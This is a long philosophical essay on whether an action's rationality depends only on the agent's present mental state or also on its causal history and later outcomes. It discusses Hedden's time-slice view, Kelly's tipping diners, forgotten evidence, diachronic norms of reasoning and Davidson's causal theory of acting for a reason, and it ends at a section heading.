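# Whether the Rationality of an Action Depends on Its Causal History or on Later Events

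## The question and the terms it needs

A theory of rationality is an account of what it makes sense for someone to do, believe or intend. Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about how much of a person's life such an account must include. Some hold the time-slice view, on which what is rational for an agent at a time depends directly only on the agent's mental states at that time. Others hold that an action's rationality depends partly on its trajectory, meaning the course of the agent's states and actions before and after it. Such views are trajectory-dependent. Much of the most exact work on the dispute concerns belief, and much, but not all, of it carries over to action.

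Two diners each want to leave a 20 percent tip. The first has a bill of $15.50 and correctly calculates a tip of $3.10. The second has a bill of $13.50 but makes an arithmetic mistake and also gets $3.10. By the time they reach the answer, both have forgotten the amount of the bill, and nothing in the second diner's mind indicates the mistake. Each puts $3.10 on the table. The example comes from Thomas Kelly's chapter *Historical versus current time slice theories in epistemology* (2016), where he uses it to test theories of justified belief. Kelly thinks only the first diner has justification for believing the answer. The corresponding question about action is whether only the first diner acted rationally in putting the money down.

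Suppose two people are alike in every way, including their savings, tastes and information. Each pays 40 for a ticket that returns 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. They differ only after the toss, when one wins and the other loses. Did the winner act rationally and the loser irrationally?

Each example is a matched pair of agents who are alike at the moment of action. The diners differ only in their past, and the ticket buyers only in their future. If one diner acts rationally and the other doesn't, rationality depends partly on what happened before the action, which is backward dependence. If one ticket buyer acts rationally and the other doesn't, rationality depends partly on later events, which is forward dependence.

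### Expected value, and judging before or after the event

Decision theory has a standard answer about the ticket buyers, which is that they stand or fall together. The usual tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A winning ticket leaves its buyer 60 ahead and a losing one leaves its buyer 40 behind, so the expected gain is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10. Keeping the money has an expected gain of zero. Buying is therefore the better choice, at least for someone to whom each unit of money matters as much as the next. (A person who needs the 40 for tonight's bed has good reason to decline, and a fuller calculation would use the value of the outcomes to that person.)

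The calculation is an ex ante assessment, which judges the choice by what the buyer could know when making it. An ex post assessment judges it by how it turned out. The loser chose exactly as well as the winner ex ante, but ex post is down 40 and would have done better to stay at home.

The stakes are higher than a ticket in Peterson's example of a heart transplant, from *An Introduction to Decision Theory*. Patients who decline the operation can expect to live about 1.5 years. Of those who accept, 71.2 percent survive for 14.8 years on average, 13.9 percent for 3.9 years and 7.8 percent for 2.1 years, while 7.1 percent die after an average of 18 days. The probability-weighted average for those who accept is about 11 years. A patient among the 7.1 percent who die early loses well over a year of life by accepting, but accepting was still the more rational choice if expected value is the right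 rule.

Peterson uses "right" and "rational" for the two standards. A decision is right if no other possible outcome would have been better than the one it led to. It is rational if the person does what she has most reason to do at the time of deciding. A decision can meet either standard without meeting the other. At Narva in 1700, King Carl of Sweden attacked a Russian army about ten times the size of his own, with little to gain and almost no prospect of success, and won because a blizzard blinded the Russians. On Peterson's account, the attack was right but irrational, while the losing ticket buyer's decision was rational but not right.

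Being rational also differs from deserving praise. Peterson describes instrumental rationality, which concerns whether the means suit the person's aim, whatever that aim is. A burglar who picks the quietest street at the quietest hour may be perfectly rational in this sense, but we need not admire him for it.

People find it hard to keep these judgements apart. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave subjects descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, along with their outcomes. The subjects understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Across five studies, they rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent or more worth trusting with the decision, when the outcome was good. The first study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision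 Quality*, found the effect again in a preregistered replication with 692. The outcome could not have changed the thinking that came before it, yet it changed how subjects rated that thinking, so a bare hunch that the successful gambler chose better is weak evidence for forward dependence. These results don't refute forward dependence, since a defender could reply that the subjects were responding to something real.

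### Actions, policies and agents

So far "rational" has applied to a choice or an action, and in the simple cases these go together, since the buyer selects an option and carries it out. People also apply the word to things that last longer than a single act, such as intentions. Someone can form an intention on Monday and carry it out on Friday, and in the meantime it can fit badly with their other beliefs and intentions. Broome, in *Rationality*, gives the example of someone who intends to visit Venice, believes they will not do so unless they buy a ticket, and does not intend to buy one.

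A policy covers many situations, and a good policy can require an act that looks bad in one of them. Refusing ever to pay blackmailers may be the best policy because it discourages them. But if a blackmailer makes a threat anyway, paying may leave the victim better off than refusing. Whether refusing is then rational is a separate question from whether the policy was worth adopting. DiGiovanni makes the same distinction in *Against dynamic consistency*. It might be reasonable ex ante to convince oneself to follow whatever plan looked best before learning the facts, but it does not follow that the later act is rational from the perspective of someone who now knows them.

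The most important distinction for the diners is between assessing an action and assessing the agent who performs it. Laurier, in *In Search of Objective Agent Rationality*, separates "it is rational for S to do X" from "S is being rational in doing X". Someone may have good reasons for an action but not do it for those reasons. A man with excellent grounds for selling his shares might sell them because of a dream, in which case selling is rational for him but he is hardly being rational in selling. For Laurier, the claim about the action concerns its fit with the person's beliefs, desires and other such states, while the claim about the agent also concerns how the person came to act. The strongest form of the claim about the agent is true only if the person acts through a rational process that starts from a rational basis, the action fits the person's other states, and the person is rational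 in being in those states.

On that strong reading, backward dependence is easy to establish, because the process that led to an action lies partly in the past. This does not defeat the time-slice view. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, one of the view's main statements, Hedden says explicitly that the view concerns what a person ought to believe. Whether the person believes it on the right basis and whether the person is a rational agent overall are further questions, which Hedden takes to be partly defined in terms of what the person ought to believe. So a defender of the view can grant that the second diner reasoned badly but deny that this makes putting down $3.10 any less sensible, given the evidence the diner now has.

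Philosophers disagree about which of these assessments comes first. Laurier starts from single actions and thoughts. Broome starts from people, and counts an attitude as irrational if the person would be more rational without it, and an act as irrational if the attitude behind it is. Broome also holds that a person's degree of rationality depends on nothing outside the mind. Suppose a hotel is on fire and a guest can escape only by jumping from the window, but the guest does not know about the fire and believes there is every reason not to jump. The guest's actual reasons favour jumping, but Broome finds it implausible that intending to jump would be in any way rational. Broome's principle does not by itself settle whether a person's rationality can depend on their earlier mental states.

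### The time-slice view as a supervenience claim

Philosophers say that properties of kind A supervene on properties of kind B when, in the slogan given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005), "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference". Its example is a forger who copies El Greco's *View of Toledo* down to the last molecule. The copy must share the original's shapes and colours, which supervene on the arrangement of the molecules, but not its authorship or auction price, which depend on where the canvas came from. The forgery and the original are a matched pair, and one can ask whether rationality is more like colour, which they must share, or more like authorship, which they don't.

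The time-slice view treats rationality like colour, as something that depends only on the present state. Hedden states the view for attitudes, holding that which attitudes a person ought to have at a time supervenes on the person's present mental state. Applied to action, the view is that what is rational for agents at a time cannot differ unless their mental states at that time differ. Feldman and Conee, in *Internalism Defended*, draw a similar consequence for belief, that any two possible individuals who are exactly alike mentally are exactly alike in what they are justified in believing.

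The claim contains "cannot", so a single genuinely matched pair with different verdicts would refute it, even if the pair were hypothetical. Such a pair is harder to construct than it looks. In Kelly's pair, the second diner's answer is false as well as badly derived, since 20 percent of $13.50 is $2.70, so a reader may be reacting to the falsehood. A stricter pair would give both diners a bill of $15.50 and have the second make two errors that cancel out.

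The minds also have to match in every relevant respect. Frise (2026), in *Justifying Memory*, points out that the example works only if the diners experience very little when they finish the sum. If the answer seems true to each of them, or feels like the result of careful work, a time-slice theorist can say that this present impression supports both equally. Without that impression, it is less obvious that even the first diner has anything to rely on. The differing verdicts also have to be about whether the action is rational. If one diner merely deserves more credit as a reasoner, the example doesn't count against the time-slice view.

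Supervenience captures most of the view, but not all of it. Suppose every possible mind contained a complete and accurate memory of its past. Any two agents with the same present mind would then have the same history, so the supervenience claim would hold even if past events alone determined what was rational. Partly to avoid difficulties with the supervenience formulation, Moon, in *Evidentialism, Time-Slice Mentalism, and Dreamless Asleep*, states the thesis in terms of grounding: only a person's mental properties at a time ground, or determine, what the person is justified in believing then. Two agents with the same present mind who differed in what they were justified in believing would still count against Moon's version, on the usual assumption that the same grounds give the same result. Failing to find such a pair would not establish his version.

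### Direct and indirect dependence

Everyone in this dispute agrees that the past matters to whether an action is rational, but it can matter directly or indirectly. It matters indirectly when it matters only through traces it has left in the present, such as memories, evidence and habits, and directly when it makes a difference even with those traces held fixed. For example, a woman might refuse grapefruit juice because her doctor warned her last year that it interferes with her tablets. Her refusal would have been odd without the warning, but the warning matters because she remembers it, and the memory is part of her present state of mind. We can test for direct dependence by comparing her with a second woman who has the same apparent memory but was never warned. If the second woman's refusal is just as rational, the first woman's depends on the warning only indirectly.

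Nearly everyone accepts indirect backward dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* calls it trivial, and Hedden's statement of the time-slice view allows for it. The dispute is about direct dependence, and it gets difficult when the traces of the past fade. Suppose the woman has forgotten the doctor, the warning and everything else that supported her belief, and simply believes that grapefruit juice is bad for her. Many philosophers think the belief is still justified. Historical theories explain this by the belief's good origin, while time-slice theories explain it by something in the present, such as her seeming to recollect that the juice is harmful. Each explanation has an awkward consequence. If justification depends on a good origin, two people with indistinguishable minds can differ in what they may reasonably believe. If seeming to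 recollect is enough, a belief that began as a baseless guess can become justified once its owner has forgotten how it began.

Later events have no comparable indirect influence, because they leave no traces in the present. An agent can only predict them, and a prediction is a present state of mind. Suppose the ticket buyer learns that the coin lands heads only 30 percent of the time. The expected gain drops from 10 to 0.3 × 60 − 0.7 × 40 = −10, so buying is no longer a good idea. The verdict changes because the forecast changed, regardless of how the coin later lands. A theory can therefore require people to look ahead and still be compatible with the time-slice view. There is forward dependence only if two agents with the same forecast get different verdicts because of what happens later.

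Later events can also be evidence about an earlier state. Frise discusses someone who cannot bring an answer to mind when asked but produces it later without having relearned it. The later recall helps an observer work out that the person had the information all along. Similarly, an investor's later explanation of a purchase may reveal that she had sound reasons when she made it. The explanation's role is then evidential, and would be constitutive only if the explanation helped to make the purchase rational.

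Logic does not rule out a constitutive role for future events. If someone believes that a ticket will win, whether the belief is true depends on the draw, and *A Dilemma for any Theory of Knowledge* considers whether a true belief's status as knowledge could also depend on later events. Almost no one, though, accepts that the justification of a belief depends on them. When Frise asked the audience at an epistemology conference who would accept this, about one philosopher in forty raised a hand. Frise argues against historical theories that if the future does not directly matter to what a person is justified in believing, some relevant difference should explain why the past does. The obvious candidate is that causes run from past to present. Frise answers that causes bear on whether a person holds a belief because of good reasons, but have no evident bearing on whether the person has good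 reasons.

This argument depends on its first premise, which is less secure for action than for belief. People act to bring something about, often over years, and some philosophers have thought that the result can affect whether the choice was justified. The best-known example is Bernard Williams's painter Gauguin, who leaves his family for his art and could be justified only by success. Anyone persuaded by such a case could reverse Frise's reasoning and ask why earlier events should not count if later ones can.

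## The view that only the present state of mind counts

Time-slice theorists treat the past and the future alike, because they think neither directly affects what is rational now. Hedden argues that people are no more required to agree with their own past opinions than with their colleagues' opinions. His example is a physicist called Frank, who favours one interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, another by mid-morning and a third at lunch, without learning anything new in between. Frank seems irrational, while physicists at a conference in Frankfurt who each favour a different interpretation do not. On Hedden's view, the physicists at the conference may disagree because they have different evidence. If they all had the same evidence, as Frank does throughout the day, they would have to agree too.

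### Two formulations

Hedden's view combines two theses. According to Synchronicity, the attitudes a person ought to have at a time do not directly depend on their attitudes at other times. According to Impartiality, a person's beliefs about their own attitudes at other times affect what they ought to think in the same way as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Synchronicity alone would let people give special weight to their own past or future opinions, because a belief about such an opinion is a present state of mind. Suppose a woman expects that after a few drinks tonight she will think she can drive home safely. That gives her no reason to think so now. But if she expects a weather forecaster, who knows far more about the weather than she does, to predict rain, she has a reason to take an umbrella. Hedden thinks how far she should defer to an opinion depends on how well informed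 and reasonable it is, no matter whose it is.

Moss (2015), in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, claims that what is rationally permissible or obligatory for a person at a time depends entirely on the person's mental states at that time. Moss also claims that these facts about particular times are the only fundamental facts about rationality, so whether someone is rational over a year or a lifetime merely follows from whether their actions and opinions were rational at the time.

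Moss's formulation explicitly covers actions, while Hedden's article deals with attitudes, mostly beliefs. Moss's formulation has no counterpart to Impartiality, but it includes a claim about which facts are fundamental, which Synchronicity as the article defines it does not. Someone could accept that what a person ought to believe at each moment depends only on that moment, but add further requirements on how people behave over an afternoon. Hedden clearly means to exclude these. In his book *Reasons without Persons*, which Lenman (2017) reviews in *Reasons without Humans*, Synchronicity is the broader claim that all requirements of rationality are synchronic (each concerns a single time). The arguments for the article's narrower claim may not establish this broader one.

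### The argument from internalism

One of Hedden's two arguments for Synchronicity goes as follows:

1. Being rational is a matter of believing and behaving sensibly, given one's perspective on the world.
2. A person's perspective at a time consists in the person's mental state at that time.
3. So what attitudes a person ought to have at a time depends only on the person's mental state at that time.

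The opening premise is a form of internalism. It holds that facts outside the mind affect what someone ought to believe only by affecting the mind. Internalists already accept that two people with the same experiences ought to believe the same things, even if one has reliable eyes and the other doesn't. Hedden argues that they should treat memory the same way. This internalism is mild because it doesn't require people to be able to tell which mental states they are in. It is even compatible with Timothy Williamson's theory that a person's evidence is whatever they know, since Williamson counts knowledge as a mental state.

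A case from Frank Arntzenius shows what follows from the argument. Guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories on arrival with memories of a mountain journey. If she goes by the mountains, they will leave her memory alone. Suppose she goes by the mountains. On the way, she can be practically certain of her route. Once she arrives, Hedden thinks, her credence (her degree of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1) that she came by the mountains should drop to 0.5, because she would have the same apparent memories if the coin had landed the other way. So a ticket that pays 100 if she came by the mountains is worth nearly 100 to her on the road, but only 50 inside the city. Its value to her drops even though nobody has tampered with her mind, and it should also be worth 50 to a traveller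 who came by sea.

### A person who divides in two

Hedden's other argument starts from puzzle cases about personal identity. In one, a woman called Pre enters a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her, vaporises her body and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Each has all of Pre's apparent memories and opinions. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre has survived as Lefty, Righty, both or neither.

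Suppose that before the trip Pre's credence that it rained in Los Angeles overnight, given that the pavements there are wet, was 0.9. Lefty steps outside and sees wet pavements. If a norm requires people to update their own earlier opinions, how confident Lefty should be that it rained depends on whether she is Pre. If she is, she should be 0.9 confident. If she is a new person who came into existence a minute ago, she has no earlier opinions to update, and the norm lets her start from any reasonable assumptions about rain and pavements. Hedden finds this absurd. He thinks Lefty's evidence settles what she ought to believe, and that nobody needs a theory of personal identity to work it out. He concludes that norms of rationality should not mention personal identity over time.

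One could replace identity with a relation that both duplicates clearly have to Pre, most obviously Derek Parfit's relation R, which is psychological continuity with the right kind of cause. Hedden objects that relation R comes in degrees, and it is hard to see how an exact updating rule could take account of them. Hedden's more important objection is that defenders of this proposal would have to explain why being R-related to an earlier thinker should matter to what one ought to believe about rain, when the relation is no evidence about rain.

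The case is persuasive against norms that mention identity, but it does less to show that the past is irrelevant. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues against the time-slice view but agrees that the norms should not depend on the metaphysics of identity. For Schwarz, one belief state develops out of another whether or not the same person has both, and we can ask how it should develop. On this approach, Pre's opinions constrain Lefty's because Lefty's grew out of them.

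### Replacing the rule for updating beliefs

Hedden's main target is conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for changing one's credences. If P₀ is someone's credence function before learning E, and P₁ is the one afterwards, the rule requires that for every proposition H,

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E).

Suppose a man is 0.8 confident that his parcel will come on Friday, given that it has left the depot. When he learns that it has left, he should become 0.8 confident that it will come on Friday. The rule is diachronic because it relates his credences at two times.

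Besides depending on identity, the rule handles forgetting badly. Someone eating cereal for breakfast is certain of doing so. Because the rule lets people become less certain only when they learn something, it requires that person to be just as certain ten years later, after forgetting the meal. Hedden thinks this requirement is crazy. A defender could say that the rule doesn't apply to forgetting, but would then need to supplement it with one that does.

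His replacement is Synchronic Conditionalization. Let P be the uniquely rational prior, a probability function that represents how plausible each proposition is before any evidence. A person whose total evidence at a time is E should then have credence P(H | E) in H. Earlier credences don't appear in the formula. If a person with evidence E₁ then learns E₂, their credence should go from P(H | E₁) to P(H | E₁ and E₂), as the old rule would also require. The two rules differ when a person loses evidence. Under the new one, the cereal eater should adopt whatever credence the remaining evidence supports.

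The replacement depends on Uniqueness, the claim that each body of total evidence makes exactly one state of belief rational. Without it, Frank could move all day between several permissible opinions and be rational at every moment. Hedden argues that people who think their evidence permits several opinions must regard their own as an accident of where they started. Many philosophers reject Uniqueness because reasonable jurors can hear the same case and disagree. Hedden answers that jurors bring different background information, and that a juror can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable in the everyday sense. For those who still reject Uniqueness, he proposes that at any given time it is irrational to be disposed to abandon one's credences for others. But a person disposed to keep their credences may still abandon them, so this requirement permits some sudden changes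 of mind.

Even Uniqueness may not be enough to account for Frank. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, asks what counts as evidence. If it includes Frank's beliefs, it changes whenever he changes his mind. If it is what Frank knows, he may lose that knowledge because his beliefs are unstable. If it is only what he is currently experiencing, it is too little to support an opinion about quantum mechanics, or about much else. Hedden needs evidence that can support ordinary beliefs but stays the same when Frank changes his mind, and it isn't obvious what that would be.

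There is also a well-known argument for keeping the old rule, which is that people who break it will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose. Suppose a woman is 0.5 confident that a company will report a profit (E) and 0.75 confident that its shares will rise (H) if it does. If she learns of a profit, however, she will be only 0.65 confident that the shares will rise. A bookmaker sells her bets 1 and 2 today, and bet 3 after the report if there is a profit. Hedden gives the payoffs, in dollars:

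| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit, shares rise | +25 | +5 | −35 | −5 |
| Profit, shares don't rise | −75 | +5 | +65 | −5 |
| No profit | 0 | −5 | no bet | −5 |

Each of the two bets has an expected value of zero, given her credences at the time. The bookmaker adds a cent to each, so she accepts both and loses about $5 whatever happens.

Hedden replies that the argument begs the question. He compares the case to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two people each make the choice that is best for them individually and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Neither need be irrational, and he thinks the same is true of the woman before the report and the woman after it. They want the same thing but disagree about which bets will pay. The position is consistent, and someone who already accepts the time-slice view has no reason to give it up because of the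 bets. But they must accept that a person can foresee a certain loss, incur it when she could have avoided it, and still make no irrational choice.

### Forgotten evidence

The contrast between historical and current time-slice theories of justified belief comes from Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman's own theory, process reliabilism, is historical. Roughly, a belief is justified if a reliable process formed and sustained it.

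Philosophers usually test this view with cases of forgotten evidence, such as the grapefruit juice case. In Schwarz's example, a renowned biologist tells someone that frogs have three livers. Years later the person still believes it but has forgotten the source. We can add a second person who got the same belief from a stranger's joke and has also forgotten the source. Both now seem to remember that frogs have three livers. Goldman's theory supports only the first person's belief, while a time-slice theory has to treat the two beliefs alike.

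Goldman thinks that time-slice theories would leave most beliefs unjustified. On these theories, a belief's past justification doesn't make it justified now, and people have long since forgotten why they believe most things. Time-slice theorists can answer that if someone generally forms beliefs about animals on decent grounds, the fact that they now have such a belief is evidence that they once had grounds for it. Both people in the example have that evidence now.

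This answer has the familiar drawback that forgetting the joke makes the belief justified. How serious that is depends on what is being assessed. Hedden's view concerns only whether people have good support for a belief (propositional justification), not whether they hold it because of that support (doxastic justification). Frise, in *About Time (and Place and Memory)*, suggests that time-slice theorists can let history help determine doxastic justification if basing a belief on a reason involves causation over time. Suppose both people enter a quiz that includes the question about frogs. Each has the same reason to answer "three" and nothing better to go on. It is hard to see what the person who heard the joke should do differently, even if the belief came from a worse source.

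Dogramaci, in *Forget and Forgive*, calls forgotten evidence an unsolved problem and proposes to approach it by asking what purpose evaluations of rationality serve. That seems a promising way to understand the disagreement. If the purpose is to guide the person answering the quiz question, a joke they have forgotten is no use to them, but it matters a great deal if the purpose is to tell other people whose word to rely on.

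Forgetting the belief itself is different. In Schwarz's *Evidentialism and time-slice epistemology*, someone learns that yew berries are poisonous but forgets this by the next day. It would be odd to require their beliefs and actions to still fit the lost information. If they eat the berries, they are unlucky, and perhaps careless for having forgotten, but their choice isn't irrational. A historical theorist can agree, since the person no longer has a belief that could be justified by its history.

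Kelly's example of diners who reach the same tip by good and bad arithmetic challenges the view with a belief that someone has only just formed through several steps, whereas Goldman's argument concerns beliefs that people keep. Kelly rejects the most popular historical theory, preservationism, on which a belief that was once justified and stays in memory remains justified unless something counts against it. Kelly still concludes that some historical theory must be true. Frise thinks this conclusion is premature, because problems for time-slice theories don't show that historical theories have fewer. Psychologists also now think that memory constantly reconstructs and adds information, which makes it more plausible that memory can generate justification in the present rather than only pass it on.

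### Can a theory about evidence avoid history?

Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, hold that whether a belief is justified depends on the quality of the believer's evidence. This general claim leaves open when the believer must have the evidence. Their stricter definition, which Moon quotes, refers to the evidence the person has at the time, and so makes evidentialism a time-slice theory. Fantl (2020), in *Evidentialism as an Historical Theory*, challenges the common assumption that evidentialism has to be a time-slice theory. An evidentialist could say that what the biologist said still counts in favour of the belief about frogs, even though the believer has forgotten it. Justification would still depend only on evidence, but two people with the same present state of mind could have different evidence.

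Schwarz thinks evidentialism goes wrong in either form. Suppose someone builds a machine that makes a perfect copy of a kitchen and the person sitting in it. Once the machine has run, the original and the copy have the same experiences and the same apparent memories of going to school. If their evidence is the same, and favours neither being the original nor being the copy, the original should be only 0.5 confident of ever having been to school. Schwarz says the original should stay confident, because they knew in advance exactly what they would experience and, judged by their earlier beliefs, none of it had any bearing on whether they went to school.

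Becoming unsure can also lose the original money. On Monday the original would pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if they once went to school. On Saturday, when the copy exists, the original would sell it back for $0.60. Hedden could dismiss the loss of 30 cents as another Prisoner's Dilemma. He would have more trouble with a variation in which a woman finds a lump in her neck that may be cancer. She arranges for someone to make 100 copies of her, each with a harmless lump. Once they exist, her evidence suggests that she is probably one of the copies, so she can be confident that her lump is harmless. If what she ought to believe depends only on her present evidence, she has made it rational to believe that her lump is harmless by doing something that has no effect on her health.

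A historical account of evidence avoids this result, since only the original has genuine memories of school. But it can't be right about another of Schwarz's cases. A treasure is in one of three chests, and a woman gives each a credence of 1/3. She looks in the red chest on Monday and the green chest on Tuesday. If she finds the treasure, an experimenter replaces her memory overnight with one of an empty chest. If only genuine memories count as evidence, what she should believe depends on where the treasure is. If it is in the blue chest, she ends up with two genuine memories of empty chests and should be nearly certain of blue. If it is in the red or green chest, her only genuine memory is of the other one being empty, so her credence in blue should be 1/2. Her credence in blue should therefore rise wherever the treasure is, and she can know this before she looks.

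Hedden's version handles the chest case better. On Wednesday the woman has the same apparent memories in all three cases, so her evidence favours none of the chests and her credence in blue stays at 1/3, which is also the answer Schwarz prefers. The chest case is therefore a problem for evidentialists who take history into account, while the copying cases are a problem for those who don't. Schwarz acknowledges that these examples are far-fetched, and a time-slice theorist can call the copying cases unfortunate losses of information. But Hedden himself relies on teletransporters and memory-altering guardians, so he can't easily object to strange cases.

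### Norms for reasoning

Podgorski grants the internalist argument but denies that it establishes Hedden's conclusion. He compares it to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno argues that because the arrow occupies a single place at each instant, it moves at no instant, and so it never moves. The conclusion doesn't follow, because motion takes place over an interval. Similarly, even if the rationality of each momentary attitude depends only on that moment, there could still be requirements on what happens over an interval. For example, a person can disobey the order "Don't move!" only over an interval.

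An internalist can accept such requirements. If a person's perspective at a moment consists in their mental state then, their perspective over an hour consists in their mental states during that hour. Podgorski proposes that diachronic norms govern processes such as reasoning, in which one mental state causes another. This would also explain why Lefty's connection to Pre by relation R matters, since that connection consists of causal links between mental states, which the norms govern.

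Processes matter because responding to reasons takes time. When a driver sees a light turn red, her foot stays on the accelerator for half a second before she brakes, although she already has decisive reason to stop. Philosophers call this gap rational delay. A norm that requires people's beliefs and actions to fit their reasons at every instant implies that she is irrational, along with everyone else who has just learned something. Allowing her a fixed grace period doesn't help much, since her reasons could change again before it ends. It seems natural to say that she is rational because she is already responding, and responding well. Na'aman's *Emotions and Process Rationality* extends the argument to emotions. A man who learns that his friend did nothing wrong will need a few minutes to stop being angry, and this hardly seems a defect in his rationality.

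Delay also causes a problem when someone loses evidence while forming a belief. Podgorski imagines a friend called Minnie, who lies about nearly everything but superstitiously keeps any promise she makes on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and Minnie has promised to come to a party. The host knows all this and begins to form a belief about whether she will come. The host will forget the date just as the belief is complete, and the remaining evidence will then suggest that Minnie is lying. Podgorski thinks the host should still form the belief that she will come, even if the host knows the date will be forgotten. Forming the opposite belief would mean ignoring good evidence to agree with evidence the host knows is misleading.

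Another case isolates the role of causation. One thinker reasons from some evidence to a conclusion. A second starts the same reasoning, but halfway through, lightning destroys both the evidence and the train of thought. Elsewhere, lightning strikes a third person and happens to leave their brain in the state of a thinker halfway through this reasoning, which they then finish. Between them, the second and third people go through every momentary state that the first does. But neither forms a belief in response to the evidence, so the reasoning involves more than its momentary parts.

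In his reply, *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden (2016) finds these cases unconvincing but allows that the general challenge may justify some requirements on processes. He insists that these would be derivative, because a pattern of reasoning is rational only insofar as it tends to lead people to satisfy the more fundamental requirements that apply at individual times.

This works well enough for the driver and the lightning, because braking in response to red lights usually leaves people doing what they have reason to do, and being struck by lightning doesn't. But it concedes a lot, since two people could now be in the same state and hold the same belief even though only one of them got there by rational reasoning. The time-slice view is left with only the claim that the norms for states explain the norms for reasoning.

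The Minnie case makes that priority harder to defend, at least when the host knows the memory is about to be lost. The host's reasoning is supposed to be good because such reasoning leads to beliefs that fit the evidence, but the host knows that this time it will lead to one that doesn't. Hedden can reply that such reasoning only has to lead to fitting beliefs in general. That reply faces a difficulty similar to the one rule utilitarians face when they tell people to follow a generally useful rule on an occasion when it does harm. If the host's reasoning is good even here, that is presumably because it makes the best use of the information available while the host is reasoning, which is a fact about the process. Hedden can instead deny that the host should form the belief, but then he lets the norm for states override better information.

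Broome raises a related problem in *Synchronic requirements and diachronic permissions* (2015). Reasoning brings people to satisfy requirements on their states, but Broome thinks that the reasoning itself is governed by permissions, which don't correspond to the requirements in any systematic way. A derivation of the kind Hedden wants would have to explain how following the permissions could still reliably lead people to satisfy the requirements. Ulf Hlobil's *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (2015) argues more simply that there are diachronic norms because there are norms of reasoning and reasoning takes time. This conclusion could be true even if the diachronic norms derive from norms on states, so the argument counts more against the claim that there are no diachronic norms than against the claim that norms on states are more basic.

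Schwarz doubts that momentary states can be more basic than the agent who has them over time. If a creature were made by stitching together one-second segments from many rational people in random order, each segment would be as rational as the person it came from, but we wouldn't recognise the whole as an agent, because having beliefs and plans at all takes time. Hedden accepts something close to this. He thinks that if a demon changed someone's experiences from moment to moment and erased their memory of the changes, their beliefs should change each time, which he considers bizarre and unfortunate but not irrational.

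### Partial plans and lucky thinkers

Justin Snedegar's objection concerns partial plans, which people fill in as they go along. Suppose a woman decides in January to spend August in Norway and leaves the booking for later. She doesn't have to book in any particular week of spring, and she has done nothing wrong if she hasn't booked by March. But if she keeps intending to go and never books, her planning has gone wrong. A time-slice theorist can say that there was a last moment when she had to book or give up the trip, and that it was incoherent at that moment to intend to go without intending to book. This reply works if she realised that the moment had come. If the good options disappeared gradually and she never thought about it, there may be no moment at which her state of mind was incoherent. Gradual failures of this kind also figure in Sergio Tenenbaum's alternative to both sides. Ryan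 Doody tries to explain why diachronic norms would seem to exist even if there were none.

Lenman thinks the time-slice view is less convincing for action than for belief. Belief aims at truth, and one can have a true belief at a moment, but action usually aims at making the world or one's life go better over a long period. A Russian nobleman who gives his money to liberal causes in his youth and to conservative causes in old age may achieve nothing. According to Lenman, the book treats stable intentions, like a good memory, as something useful that rationality doesn't require. But the book also relies on Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday, although he cares as much as anyone when Tuesday comes. Lenman points out that this man seems irrational precisely because his attitude to Tuesday's pain changes when Tuesday arrives.

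The book's ideal thinkers have no need to reason, because they already have the right beliefs and make the right decisions. Lenman therefore imagines Professor Lucky, who settles every question at random and, by an astronomical coincidence, always reaches the belief or decision that her evidence and the correct preferences would support. Lenman thinks she is not rational in any meaningful sense. Hedden can use the derivative norms from his reply to Podgorski to agree that her method is terrible, since choosing at random tends to go wrong. He would still have to say that she ought to do each thing she decides to do. A friend who knew the odds could give her the same advice, which makes this verdict less strange than it sounds. But she does not make her decisions because of the reasons that support them.

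## How the action was produced: reasons, habits and self-monitoring

Professor Lucky always has a good reason for what she does, but the reason never leads her to do it. Her actions lack basing, the relation between an action and the reason for which someone does it. Whatever leads people to act does so before they act, if only just before, so basing is one way an action's rationality might depend on its causal history.

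### Acting for a reason

A cook wants a tasty stew and believes that sage would improve it. He adds sage, but only because he mistakes it for parsley. He had a reason to add sage, but he didn't add it for that reason. Donald Davidson, who gave this example, held that acting for a reason requires the reason to cause the action.

Davidson first defended this view in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). What he calls a primary reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions with a certain property and a belief that the action, under a particular description, has that property. A pro attitude can be anything from a moral conviction to a passing whim. The cook wants to improve the stew and believes that adding sage would improve it. The description matters because one action can have several. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may also unknowingly alert a prowler. He performs only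 one action, but his wish for light is his reason for turning on the light and not for alerting the prowler.

Davidson pointed out that someone can have a justification for an action, and perform it, without performing it because of that justification. The cook is an example. Other philosophers at the time thought that a reason explains an action by justifying it, and that this has nothing to do with causation. Anyone who leaves out causation has to explain in some other way what it is to act because of a reason.

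A person's reasons can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't let go on purpose.

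Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The chain can also deviate after the agent has acted. Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* discusses an example in which a man fires at an enemy and kills her only because the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her. Brewer uses the climber to argue that acting for a reason requires more than having a reason that both causes the action and makes sense of it. Davidson agreed that the reason must cause the action "in the right way", but he gave up hope of explaining that way without circularity.

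### How much of the past basing needs

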